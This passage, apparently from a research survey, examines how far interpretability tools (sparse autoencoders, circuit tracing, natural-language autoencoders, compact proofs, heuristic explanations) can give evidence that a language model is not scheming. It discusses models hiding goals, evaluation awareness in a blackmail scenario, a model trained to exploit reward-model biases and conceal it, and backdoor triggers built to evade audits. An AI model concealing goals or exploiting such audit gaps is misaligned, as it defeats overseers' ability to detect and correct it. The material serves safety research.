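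He therefore expected that, even if the field went well, its evidence would shift his odds against scheming by no more than a factor of ten. For someone who starts out 20% confident that a model is scheming, a tenfold shift reduces that to about 2.4%, a substantial improvement that still leaves reason to keep looking. Shlegeris likewise thought there was probably no single threshold, and that evidence for safety would build up gradually as the explained share grew.

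Evidence that a model *is* scheming could be much easier to get, because researchers who find a suspicious mechanism can build an input that triggers it and watch what the model does. Habryka hoped that researchers could use interpretability in the near term to detect blatant scheming that a model leaves out of its chain of thought. Greenblatt thought that a linear probe trained to recognise deception would detect this better. Nanda agreed that a probe was the obvious thing to try first, but would trust a feature that an autoencoder had found without supervision somewhat more.

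### What the model loses without the error term

One way to check Nanda's point about clumsy surgery is to compare the autoencoder's error with a meaningless disturbance of the same size. Gurnee found that the error did more damage than random noise, but according to Engels and colleagues, the gap disappeared when Stefan Heimersheim, Jake Mendel and Daniel Lee replaced the random noise with differences between real activations. The extra damage is therefore no longer a reason to think that the error contains unusually important computation. The error still can't be assumed harmless, because moving an activation towards another real one also does damage.

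Engels and colleagues took a more direct approach. Using autoencoders for a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, they split each error into its linear and nonlinear parts, ran the model on the reconstruction plus one part at a time, and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part perhaps did slightly better than its size would predict.

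This matters because the nonlinear error is harder to explain. A new autoencoder trained on it left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable by an automated test. Yet on ordinary text, the model gets about as much use from the nonlinear error as from the linear error, so an auditor can't assume that the model mostly ignores whatever resists explanation. These experiments measured only next-token prediction, so they don't show what the model uses the nonlinear error for.

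### Replacement models and error nodes

An autoencoder describes what one layer holds, so following a computation through the network also requires explaining the steps between layers. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder. It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it takes the MLPs' inputs and predicts their outputs. A feature at one layer can also contribute to the predicted outputs of every later layer.

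Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes a full replacement model, which runs on the transcoder's predictions at every layer, so errors at early layers feed into later ones. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of Anthropic's paper, reports that the replacement model built from the largest transcoder predicted the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. This figure is not comparable with the 10% of GPT-4's compute, because the GPT-4 figure comes from replacing a single layer of a very large model, while the 50% comes from replacing the MLPs throughout a small one.

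The local replacement model applies to one prompt at a time and adds back the transcoder's errors, so its output exactly matches the original model's. *Cross layer transcoders attribution graphs circuit tracing*, a blog post on the method, describes an error node for each token at each layer, which holds the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. A 100-token prompt in an 18-layer model has 1,800 error nodes. Researchers then draw a graph of how features influenced one another in producing the answer, with the error nodes included as possible influences.

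The local model would recover 100% of the loss by construction, so this score doesn't measure how good the explanation is. The share of influence on the answer that passes through error nodes is a better indication. The graph can show that an error node pushed the model towards a particular word, but not what the node represents or what earlier computation produced it. The graph is still more useful to an auditor than a single percentage, because it locates the unexplained influence at particular tokens and layers. An error node would be worth investigating if it had a strong effect at the point that determined whether the model reported a fault.

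Error nodes don't contain everything that the graph leaves unexplained. The local model copies its attention patterns from the original model, so the graph takes these patterns as given and does not explain why the model attended to particular earlier tokens. If a model made a decision through its attention patterns, the graph would not show how, even in its error nodes.

The explained part can also mislead. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested transcoders on a toy network that computes simple logical functions and whose true mechanism was known. The transcoder sometimes replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of separate single steps. Its outputs still matched the network's, so there was little visible error even though the mechanism was wrong. The usual penalty for having many active features encouraged this, because a long chain can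 take more features to describe than a few shortcuts. In real language models, single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes gave sharply different accounts of the same behaviour, though the paper calls that evidence preliminary. A tendency to flatten several steps into one would be a particular problem for anyone looking for signs of multi-step planning.

### Descriptions in English

The natural language autoencoders that Anthropic used in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 describe an activation in prose rather than with features. One model writes the description, and another rebuilds the activation from it. Both are first trained on summaries of the preceding text, which typically explains 30–40% of the variance, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Reinforcement learning on reconstruction quality then raises the figure to 60–80%. Progress is roughly linear in the logarithm of the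 number of training steps, so each further gain takes more steps than the last. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an outside replication on the open-weight model Qwen that reached 70%, compared with 75% for Anthropic's version, which had five times as much training data.

These figures are shares of variance, not of performance, so they shouldn't be compared with the 98.2% for GPT-4. They are also a poor guide to how useful the descriptions are. The tool for Opus 4.6 explained less variance throughout training than the tools for two smaller Claude models, but its descriptions did best on four of five tests of whether they contained information the researchers knew was in the activation. This comparison is loose because the models themselves differ.

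The two models could develop a private code, so that the text means one thing to an auditor and another to the model that rebuilds the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The researchers think enough further training would probably produce such a code.

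A more immediate problem is that the descriptions contain many false statements, and further training did not reduce the rate. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records might name a source that the passage never mentions. Descriptions are more reliable about general themes than about details, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more reliable than claims that don't. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no such check for claims about what the model is thinking. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that a description could say a model was reasoning about being tested when the activation encodes no such reasoning.

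Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied how likely Opus 4.6 was to believe it was being tested. They compared tests with real use, rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and pushed the model's activations towards or away from the idea of testing. In all three cases, the descriptions mentioned testing more or less often, as expected. They then took 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as aware, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. This comes close to what Habryka hoped for in 2023.

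The same experiment shows that an auditor can conclude little when the descriptions reveal nothing. In the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the descriptions mentioned testing less often than the model's own text did. Sampling explains part of this, since a sample of 50 tokens from a response of several thousand will usually miss a short remark. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it. The researchers could notice this omission only because the model had written the thought out.

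They also tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit a set of biases in the systems that score AI answers, such as supposedly giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent investigated the model and succeeded if it found that the model knew it was exploiting these biases. Agents with the natural language tool could do this without seeing the training data, whereas sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Success depended on which layer the tool was trained on. The output mentioned the scoring systems when the layer was just before the middle of the network, but only individual biases when it was two-thirds of the way through, so an auditor using only the later layer would have missed the connection between the biases and the scoring systems.

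Shlegeris warned in 2023 that tests of this kind are hard to interpret. If the people who build the deceptive model are limited to simple training methods, the deception may be much easier to find than deception that arises naturally. If they can use any method, they can design the model to defeat the tool, even if the tool would have caught a model that learned to scheme naturally. Success on Haiku 3.5 therefore shows that the tool can find a hidden goal, but not how often it would miss one.

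### Evidence without a guarantee

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track, with a real chance of success if it moved fast enough. Nanda, who had once hoped that interpretability would make advanced AI reliably safe, took a more modest view that year. In a July interview with Robert Wiblin, he said he had moved from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". He no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceiving anyone, and he didn't expect anything else to guarantee it either (*Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*).

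Some of Nanda's reasons go back to the 2023 dialogue. Models seem to have a clean, understandable core and a long tail of half-learned heuristics and special cases. He guesses that important abilities, including deception, belong to the core, but he can't be sure. Researchers also have no independent record of what a model computes, so they judge their explanations by proxies such as reconstruction error. Showing that something is absent from a model is harder still. Nanda asks whether an auditor would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model, and thinks current methods fall far short of the certainty that high stakes require. He had in effect come to agree with much of what Greenblatt and Shlegeris had told him, but he reached a different conclusion about whether the work was worth doing.

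Nanda argues for continuing because a safeguard can be valuable without being reliable, provided that it fails on different occasions from the others. Suppose that reading a model's chain of thought catches 80% of dangerous actions, and so does a probe on its activations. Together they miss only 4% if their failures are independent, but 20% if they always fail on the same actions. A model that has learned to write innocent-looking reasoning may still have revealing activations, so there is some reason to expect the failures to differ. Probes also use little enough compute to run all the time, and can trigger a slower check that uses more compute when something looks wrong. By December 2025, as he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda had moved his team from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to methods that it could test on practical safety tasks.

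Interpretability can also suggest explanations for odd behaviour. If researchers can then confirm an explanation in some other way, it hardly matters how much of the model remains unexplained. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The natural language descriptions showed the model persistently representing the user as a native Russian speaker, well before it wrote any Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found examples that matched.

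## Proofs that assume the worst about the unexplained part

Loss recovered is measured only on text that someone has tested, but an auditor would prefer a limit that holds for every input. Researchers have proved such limits for a few very small networks. They assume that the unexplained part pushes the network towards the wrong answer as hard as its weights allow, much as evaluators of covert channels assumed ideal conditions for the spy.

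*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. The researchers trained 151 transformers to output the largest number in a list of four, each from 0 to 63. Each network has a single layer with one attention head and no MLP, and on average the networks are right on 99.92% of lists. There are only about 16.8 million possible lists, so a computer can prove a network's exact accuracy by trying them all, but each extra number in the list multiplies the computation by at least 64. At the other extreme, proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation. The researchers wanted to know whether understanding a network would let them prove a useful lower bound on its accuracy with much less computation than trying every list.

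Each proof combines a program that computes a number from the weights of any network with this design and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A mistaken explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. Sparse autoencoders and descriptions in English don't offer this protection.

### How the bound works

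The networks find the largest number by attending to it and copying it to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. The last number's direct path to the output and the order of the list have little effect.

This account is only approximately true of the weights. For example, the attention scores form a matrix with an entry for each pair of numbers, and any matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns of decreasing size. In these networks the first pattern, a score that rises with the size of the number, is about 620 times as large as the second. It is the understood piece, and everything else in the matrix is a remainder. The proof then takes four steps:

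1. Split the weight matrices into understood pieces and remainders.
2. Use the understood pieces to calculate how far the right answer's score leads the best wrong answer's.
3. Calculate the most that each remainder could reduce this lead.
4. Add up these reductions. If the total is smaller than the lead, the network must give the right answer.

The share of lists that pass is a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

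Suppose the understood part of a network gives each whole number $t$ in a list a score of $2t$, so the largest number leads any smaller one by at least 2. The first remainder changes each score by at most 0.2 in either direction. At worst it lowers the right answer's score by 0.2 and raises a wrong answer's score by 0.2, which reduces the lead by 0.4. A second remainder can reduce the lead by at most 0.7 and a third by at most 0.5. Together, the three can reduce the lead by at most 1.6, which is less than 2, so the network is right on every list.

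A fourth remainder of at most 0.5 would bring the total to 2.1. The proof would then fail for every list whose two largest values differ by 1, such as 17 and 18, but would still work for lists with a wider gap, where the lead is at least 4. The four remainders might actually change the lead on some list by +0.1, −0.3, +0.2 and −0.1, a total of −0.1. The network could be right on every list even if the proof can't show it.

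This limits the remainders' effect on the answer, not the information they contain or the computation they perform. Whatever they compute, they could not change the answer on the lists that pass. But the proof needs an exact definition of a wrong answer. There is one for "the largest of four numbers", but nobody has written one for "does not deceive the user".

### What the proofs cost and what they guarantee

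Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. The most successful of those that need little compute is one they call cubic. It relies on the fact that a network is right on a given list if it is right on every list made from that list's largest number, its last number and at most one other of its numbers. The program therefore only has to consider combinations of three numbers, however long the list is.

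Strategies that use less computation avoid going through all the combinations of three. For example, they add the worst case for one component over all possible last numbers to the worst case for another. This loses accuracy because the two worst cases may require the same number to have different values. The researchers reduced this loss by moving one component's average effect into the other before taking the worst cases. Without this trick, the bound for the basic sub-cubic strategy fell from 70% to 35%.

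The table gives the approximate number of arithmetic operations and the average accuracy that each strategy guarantees, for lists of four and of twenty numbers:

| Strategy | Operations, 4 numbers | Accuracy bound | Operations, 20 numbers | Accuracy bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try every list | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{148}$ | 99.5% (estimated) |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{29}$ | 88.4% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{24}$ | 56.1% |
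| Sub-cubic, simplified attention matrix | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% | $2^{24}$ | 54.7% |
| Sub-cubic, attention matrix never multiplied out | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% | $2^{24}$ | 32.2% |

For lists of four numbers, trying every list takes about four million times as much computation as the cubic proof, whose bound is less than five percentage points weaker. For twenty numbers, trying every list would take about $2^{70}$ times the computation that trained GPT-3, while the cubic proof takes less than two minutes. The proofs in the last two rows save almost no computation at this size, because the researchers never found a way to bound the copying step without multiplying out its matrices in full.

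They also measured how much each strategy leaves unexplained, by counting the free numbers that the program has to check by brute force. This count falls from about a billion for trying every list to about 16,000 for the cubic proof and 4,000–8,000 for the sub-cubic ones. The guarantee weakens as the count falls, because each further simplification departs slightly more from what the network does.

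Even the cubic proof fails, on average, to certify 4.7% of four-number lists, or nearly 790,000 of them, although the networks get only about 13,000 wrong. A network that had learned to misbehave on one particular list could get the same score. In AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), a podcast interview, Gross said that the same strategies can be used to give dangerous inputs more weight, or to try to prove that no input fails, but that the bounds might be much worse.

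### Remainders that cancel in practice

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. To save computation, the researchers simplified each matrix separately, which left a small remainder in each. They then had to assume the remainders combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee trivial.

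One of their own tools shows where the loss comes from. Only differences between scores matter, so for a row of numbers $a$ and a matrix $B$, they bound the largest difference between two entries of the product by

$$\max_{i,j}\big[(aB)_i-(aB)_j\big] \le \sum_k |a_k|\,\max_{i,j}\,(B_{ki}-B_{kj}).$$

Let $a = (1,-1)$ and let both rows of $B$ be $(3,0)$. The rows cancel, so the product $aB$ is $(0,0)$ and the true difference is zero. The bound is $3+3=6$, because taking absolute values discards the signs that made the rows cancel. The bound takes little compute because it skips calculating the product, which would reveal the cancellation. It was still tight enough to keep some of the proofs that needed the least compute from giving trivial guarantees.

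In the interview, Gross said he thought that deleting the remainder from the attention scores slightly improved the network. By the usual tests, then, the remainder does nothing, but proving this takes a lot of computation. Multiplying a few matrices would be feasible even in a large model, but large models put nonlinear steps between the matrices, and the proof then has to consider all the ways those steps might respond. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up across layers.

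One remedy is to change the network. Gross was advising projects that fine-tune networks to suppress remainders that serve no purpose. This won't work for a remainder that is noise in one computation and essential to another. He suggested that such a network might need its random-looking arrangements replaced with systematic ones. Random directions in a high-dimensional space hardly overlap, but confirming this means comparing every pair. Someone who chose the directions by a rule could use the rule to prove that they hardly overlap.

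### Larger networks

Later work has added nonlinear steps, still in very small networks. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their proofs ran about three times as fast as trying every input. They guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but nothing for about half. Many of that half worked differently from how the explanation described, so the failed proofs had exposed gaps in it.

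An earlier published explanation of the same kind of network gave a guarantee of 0% every time. Researchers had supported it by changing parts of a network and observing the effects, but Wu and colleagues got similar results on a network where the explanation could not be true. The proofs were therefore a stricter test than those experiments, but Wu and colleagues warn that a poor bound can also come from translating a good explanation clumsily into a proof. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) deals with another nonlinear layer that earlier work had left unexplained, in networks that add numbers as on a clock face.

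*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) takes the approach to small language models. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the activations of many layers from one shared set of features, and in principle a computer could turn any crosscoder into a proof without someone having to write one for each network. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the limit on the error at layer $l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l,$$

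where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input and $\delta_l$ is the new error that the crosscoder introduces there. If every layer could double an error and added 0.1 of its own, the limit after ten layers would be about 102, even if the actual errors mostly cancelled.

For a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the error terms were too large to guarantee anything about the whole model, although the bounds for individual MLP layers were informative. Part of the error comes from features that affect the same neuron together. On average, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of a neuron's total input from features. Training the crosscoder to reduce such overlaps raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, so researchers can at least choose explanations that are easier to prove things about.

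Proofs can also handle larger networks by covering fewer inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a finding about one input, such as which tokens receive the most attention, and certifies that the finding holds for every input within a set distance of it. This rules out findings that a tiny change to the input would overturn, but it gives an auditor little protection against a trigger that looks nothing like the inputs already examined.

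### Assuming no coincidence without a reason

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which helped fund the original proofs, concluded that guarantees of this kind will not work for large networks because, according to its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, proving a lack of structure is hard in general. For example, because nothing suggests that any digit of π is special, a person can sensibly estimate that zeros make up a tenth of its digits without being able to prove it.

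ARC wants to reason about networks in the same way. A heuristic explanation takes into account all the structure anyone has pointed out and assumes the rest has none, so by default the remainders mostly cancel instead of adding up. The conclusion can be revised if someone finds a pattern in them. For the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, ARC's heuristic estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

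ARC judges a heuristic explanation by surprise accounting, which adds two quantities measured in bits. The first is the surprise in the explanation itself, meaning the number of things that happened to work out for no apparent reason. The second is how surprising the network's behaviour remains once the explanation is known.

Its worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The circuit looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. If each output were a coin toss, this would be 256 bits of surprise. The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs. Noting this adds one bit to the explanation and reduces the remaining surprise to $256\log_2(4/3) \approx 106$ bits. The bottom half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the top half, so the OR of the two is always TRUE and no surprise remains.

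| What the explanation includes | Bits to state it | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The third row barely improves on the second, because the new pattern takes almost as many bits to state as it explains. The totals also depend on assuming that each gate is equally likely to be AND or OR, and a different starting assumption would change them. Still, the method gives the unexplained part a size in bits. Unlike the capacity of an error term, this size measures how much understanding is missing, but it does not limit what the unexplained part can do.

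### Networks with a few hundred weights

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, shows how much work remains in this programme. It is a collection of trained networks with only 8 to 1,408 parameters each. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest.

The network for lists of two numbers has ten parameters and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. ARC explained it with about 40 bits of surprise. Checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights took 14 bits, and comparing pairs of coefficients in four regions of the input space took 4 bits. The other 22 came from checking that the coefficients in two further regions were equal to within one part in 2,048. ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total is no larger than the bits of selection that training applied to the weights,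 and it considers 40 bits a plausible figure for that selection.

The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it studied closely has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of its 16 hidden neurons do, such as keeping track of the largest number so far. Most of the other 11 have many connections, and the same analysis did not work on them. With what it had learned, ARC could build a 22-neuron network by hand that was right 99% of the time, but it could not explain the trained network's accuracy.

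Gross and colleagues proved useful bounds for networks with about 8,300 parameters, but those networks rely on one dominant pattern, and proving a lower bound is less demanding than full understanding. Even for the 432-parameter network, ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the accuracy from the weights as efficiently as by running the network on random lists. Gemma 2 2B has several million times as many parameters as that network.

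Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC (2026) do something similar for networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, without running any inputs, and is especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. It estimated probabilities a hundred times too small for a sample of 5,695 random inputs to detect, with a typical error under 30%, using about as much computation as running that sample. This would be very useful for auditing a trained model, because a trigger for bad behaviour is a rare event, but extending the method to trained networks is an open problem.

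### A remainder arranged on purpose

A heuristic estimate gives up a proof's protection against the worst case. Suppose the right answer leads by 20 and there are 100 remainders, each of which can change the lead by 0.5 in either direction. If they all reduced the lead, it would fall by 50, so a worst-case proof can't certify the answer. If their signs are random and independent, the total change is typically about 5, and the heuristic estimate is that the answer is almost certainly right. But if training has aligned the remainders so that they all reduce the lead on one unusual input, the network fails on that input. The worst-case proof allowed for this failure, while the heuristic estimate stays wrong until someone notices the pattern.

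Daniel Filan, who interviewed Gross for AXRP, pointed out that treating weights as random is probably a bad idea if someone may have chosen them adversarially. He suggested the auditor could instead calculate a random sample of the entries in a product of matrices, so the randomness comes from the auditor. This would catch a remainder that is large in many places. But if only one of 4,096 entries is large, a sample of 50 has just a 1.2% chance of including it.

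ARC expects to have to build the explanation in parallel with training, as the structure forms, partly to account for possible backdoors (hidden triggers that someone has planted). Wu and colleagues likewise think that handling trained or adversarially chosen networks will probably require access to the training history or the selection process. A developer could keep such a record, but an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights would not have it.

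A heuristic estimate of how often a network misbehaves can be accurate and still not reflect the risk from deliberately chosen inputs. Suppose a network misbehaves only when a cryptographic hash of its input (a scrambled summary that looks random) equals a secret 64-bit value. The heuristic estimate would correctly put the chance that a random input triggers the misbehaviour at 1 in $2^{64}$. But someone who has prepared a suitable input can trigger it every time. An attempt to prove that no input causes the misbehaviour would fail, because such an input exists.

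## How much computation weights can hold, and how little a goal needs

When a proof about a model fails, some of the model's weights remain unexplained. The number of unexplained weights might still limit how much hidden computation they can hold, because each weight holds a finite number of bits and a model's weights have to encode every routine it can run. Theorists have estimated how many features a given number of weights can compute, and the number is large. Experiments with small updates, however, suggest that a broad change in behaviour can take as little as a few hundred bits.

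### Computing more features than there are neurons

Superposition lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions, but the network also has to compute with those features. For example, it may have to detect combinations such as "the text is a contract and the deadline has passed". Each detector computes a logical AND, which is true only when both inputs are true. If every AND had its own neuron, 1,000 neurons could compute 1,000 of them.

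Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that a large enough network can compute far more ANDs than it has neurons. In the simplest version of their construction, each AND gets a random set of neurons, and the sets overlap.

Suppose each set contains 20 of 1,000 neurons. An active input adds 1 to every neuron in its AND's set. Each neuron subtracts 1 from its total and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. All 20 neurons therefore output 1 if both inputs are active and 0 if only one is. The next layer averages the set's outputs. Two random sets share 0.4 neurons on average, so interference from another AND usually shifts this average by 0.1 at most. Treating anything below 0.5 as zero removes the interference.

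The method depends on few inputs being active at once, and the main construction allows two. Allowing $v$ active inputs multiplies the required network size by a factor on the order of $v2^v\log m$ for $m$ inputs, and $v2^v$ alone exceeds 10,000 when $v$ is ten. Later work by Adler and others found the same technique in small networks after ordinary training, so it may well occur in real models.

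### What the parameter count limits

Adler and Shavit also prove a lower bound on the parameters needed. Suppose an engineer wants one network design that can compute a set of $m$ ANDs in any order, with only the weights changing from one order to another. There are $m!$ possible orders, and each needs its own setting of the weights. For three ANDs there are six orders, so the weights must hold at least $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits. In general,

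$$\text{bits in the weights} \ge \log_2(m!) \approx m(\log_2 m - 1.44).$$

A network needs at least 18.5 million bits to compute a million ANDs, or 18.5 bits per AND. If it may be wrong on 10% of the test inputs, the minimum falls to about 14.5 million bits. The bound comes only from counting the possible settings of the weights, so it applies to any architecture. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters needed for $m$ ANDs grows at least in proportion to $m\log m$.

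A model therefore needs many more neurons to compute a given number of features than to represent them. The number of features that $n$ neurons can represent may grow exponentially with $n$, but the number that a layer of $n$ neurons can compute grows no faster than about $n^2/\log n$. This helps an auditor, because a layer can't perform as many hidden computations as there are directions available in activation space.

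An auditor can also use the bound to calculate how much computation a given number of unexplained parameters could hold. Suppose 100 million parameters are unexplained, about 1% of Gemma 2 9B, and the auditor knows what all the others do. In a 16-bit format, the unexplained parameters hold at most 1.6 billion bits. Setting $m(\log_2 m - 1.44)$ equal to 1.6 billion gives $m \approx 65$ million, so no design could use those parameters to compute more than about 65 million extra ANDs in whatever order someone asked for. That is four times the number of features in the largest dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained for GPT-4.

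This ceiling is high, and it doesn't strictly apply to a particular network. A program of a few lines can list a billion prime numbers, although a list of a billion arbitrary numbers would take billions of bits. A network can likewise compute a huge number of features from few parameters if the features follow a pattern. Adler and Shavit point out that their bound holds for almost all functions in a class but not necessarily for a particular one, and that it describes what an architecture could express before training. They suggest a possible way to extend it to language models, by showing that different orderings of the training text lead to different models, but they do not attempt the proof.

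The bound also assumes that the order of the outputs matters. If only the set of ANDs matters, a million ANDs chosen from all the pairs of 10,000 inputs need at least about 7 bits each. Needing fewer bits per feature raises the ceiling on how many features the weights can compute. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), anyone using the bound to compress a real model would first have to show that the model's task and parameter count meet its assumptions. An auditor using the bound would also have to show this.

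Some of the constants needed for a realistic figure are unknown. Most features in a language model are probably not simple ANDs of two others, and nobody knows how many bits a typical one takes to specify, or how close a real network could come to the ceiling. Adler and Shavit's construction uses on the order of $m\log^2 m$ parameters, which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of $\log m$ (about 20 for a million features) and a constant they don't calculate.

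### Packing whole circuits into one network

A plan would need more than separate ANDs. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) concluded that $T$ small networks, each with $n$ parameters and doing its own task over several layers, would fit inside a large network of about $kTn$ parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, if no more than $k$ of them were active at once. They doubted that any construction could use fewer than $Tn$ parameters, because every operation takes some bits to specify.

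Part of their mathematics was wrong, because the errors in their construction grew too quickly from layer to layer. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, corrected it. The main problem is that signals from active circuits leak into inactive ones and return as noise in the next layer. Their version suppresses most of this noise by keeping neurons at zero unless an active circuit is using them. For a network with $D$ neurons per layer and circuits with $d$ neurons per layer, of which $z$ are active at once, the limit is roughly

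$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{D^2}{z^2d^2},$$

again ignoring logarithmic factors. If $D$ is 4,096 and $d$ is 4, giving each circuit its own neurons would allow 1,024 circuits. The formula allows about a million if only one is active at a time and about 10,000 if ten are. With 32 active, it allows only 1,024, so superposition gains nothing. Other constructions might do better. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, used layers that correct errors to let a network of width $d$ imitate circuits of width about $d^{1.5}$ at great depth.

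In a practical test, far fewer circuits fit than the formula allows. *Rotations in Superposition* describes a network with hand-set weights in which each circuit rotates its own two-dimensional vector at each of six layers. With 1,000 neurons per layer and four per circuit, giving each circuit its own neurons would allow 250 circuits. The formula, ignoring its unknown constants, would allow 62,500 if only one were active at a time. Fitting even about 500 was hard because noise built up and ruined the computation.

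Bushnaq says there that he doubts any real model comes close to one circuit per weight. In his early attempts to split the weights of GPT-2 small into independent pieces, the number of simple pieces he found rarely exceeded the number of neurons in a layer. If he is right, the unexplained part of a model computes far less than the ceiling allows. But this is evidence about what training tends to produce and how well one construction works, so an auditor can't use it to lower the ceiling.

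### How many bits a parameter holds

The ceiling of 65 million ANDs assumed that all 16 bits of each parameter were usable. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much trained models actually store. They trained small transformers, mostly with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on strings of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each string contains $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits, and because the tokens are random, a model can predict them only by memorising them. If a string can be encoded in 100 bits using a trained model's predictions, the model has stored the other 604 bits.

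Total storage across all the strings rose with the size of the dataset, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision went unused.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, 100 million unexplained parameters would store 360 million bits, or 45 megabytes, and the bound for ANDs would fall from 65 million to 16 million. This is an estimate rather than a true upper limit, because training may not find the weights that store the most. For this reason, Morris and colleagues call their measurements a lower bound on capacity. The number of bits per parameter also varies between experiments. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 for another family of small transformers that memorised random labels, and also treats this as the storage achieved rather than the maximum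 possible.

How much random data a model can memorise is also weak evidence of how much computation it can do. Reciting a string and planning several steps ahead may take a similar number of bits in the weights but very different amounts of computation when the model runs.

### Broad changes from small updates

Recent work on fine-tuning (training an existing model further) suggests that a harmful goal takes far fewer than billions of bits to encode, so a ceiling of millions of features may be too high to be useful.

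Researchers often fine-tune a model by freezing its weights and training a small addition called an adapter. The smallest standard kind has rank one. It changes the output of a weight matrix $W$ for an input $x$ to

$$W'x = Wx + a\,(b\cdot x),$$

where the vectors $a$ and $b$ are the only things trained. The adapter calculates a single number, $b\cdot x$, and adds that multiple of a fixed vector to the output.

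Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that a single rank-one adapter can make a model broadly misaligned. They trained models on narrow sets of bad advice, such as risky financial advice, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions on unrelated subjects. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which examines how robust this effect is, uses the same minimal setup on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. That model has over 14 billion parameters, while a rank-one adapter on one of its matrices has fewer than 20,000. However, the setup multiplies the adapter's output by a large factor, so an update with few parameters may still have a large effect on the model.

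*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) went much further. Rank-one adapters on all the matrices in Qwen2.5-7B would have about 2.5 million trainable parameters, according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026). Morris and colleagues replaced each adapter with a combination of fixed random matrices, placed along the most important directions of the original weights. They trained only the strengths of these matrices and shared each strength among many layers, so they could adjust all 196 of the model's main weight matrices with 13 numbers, or 208 bits.

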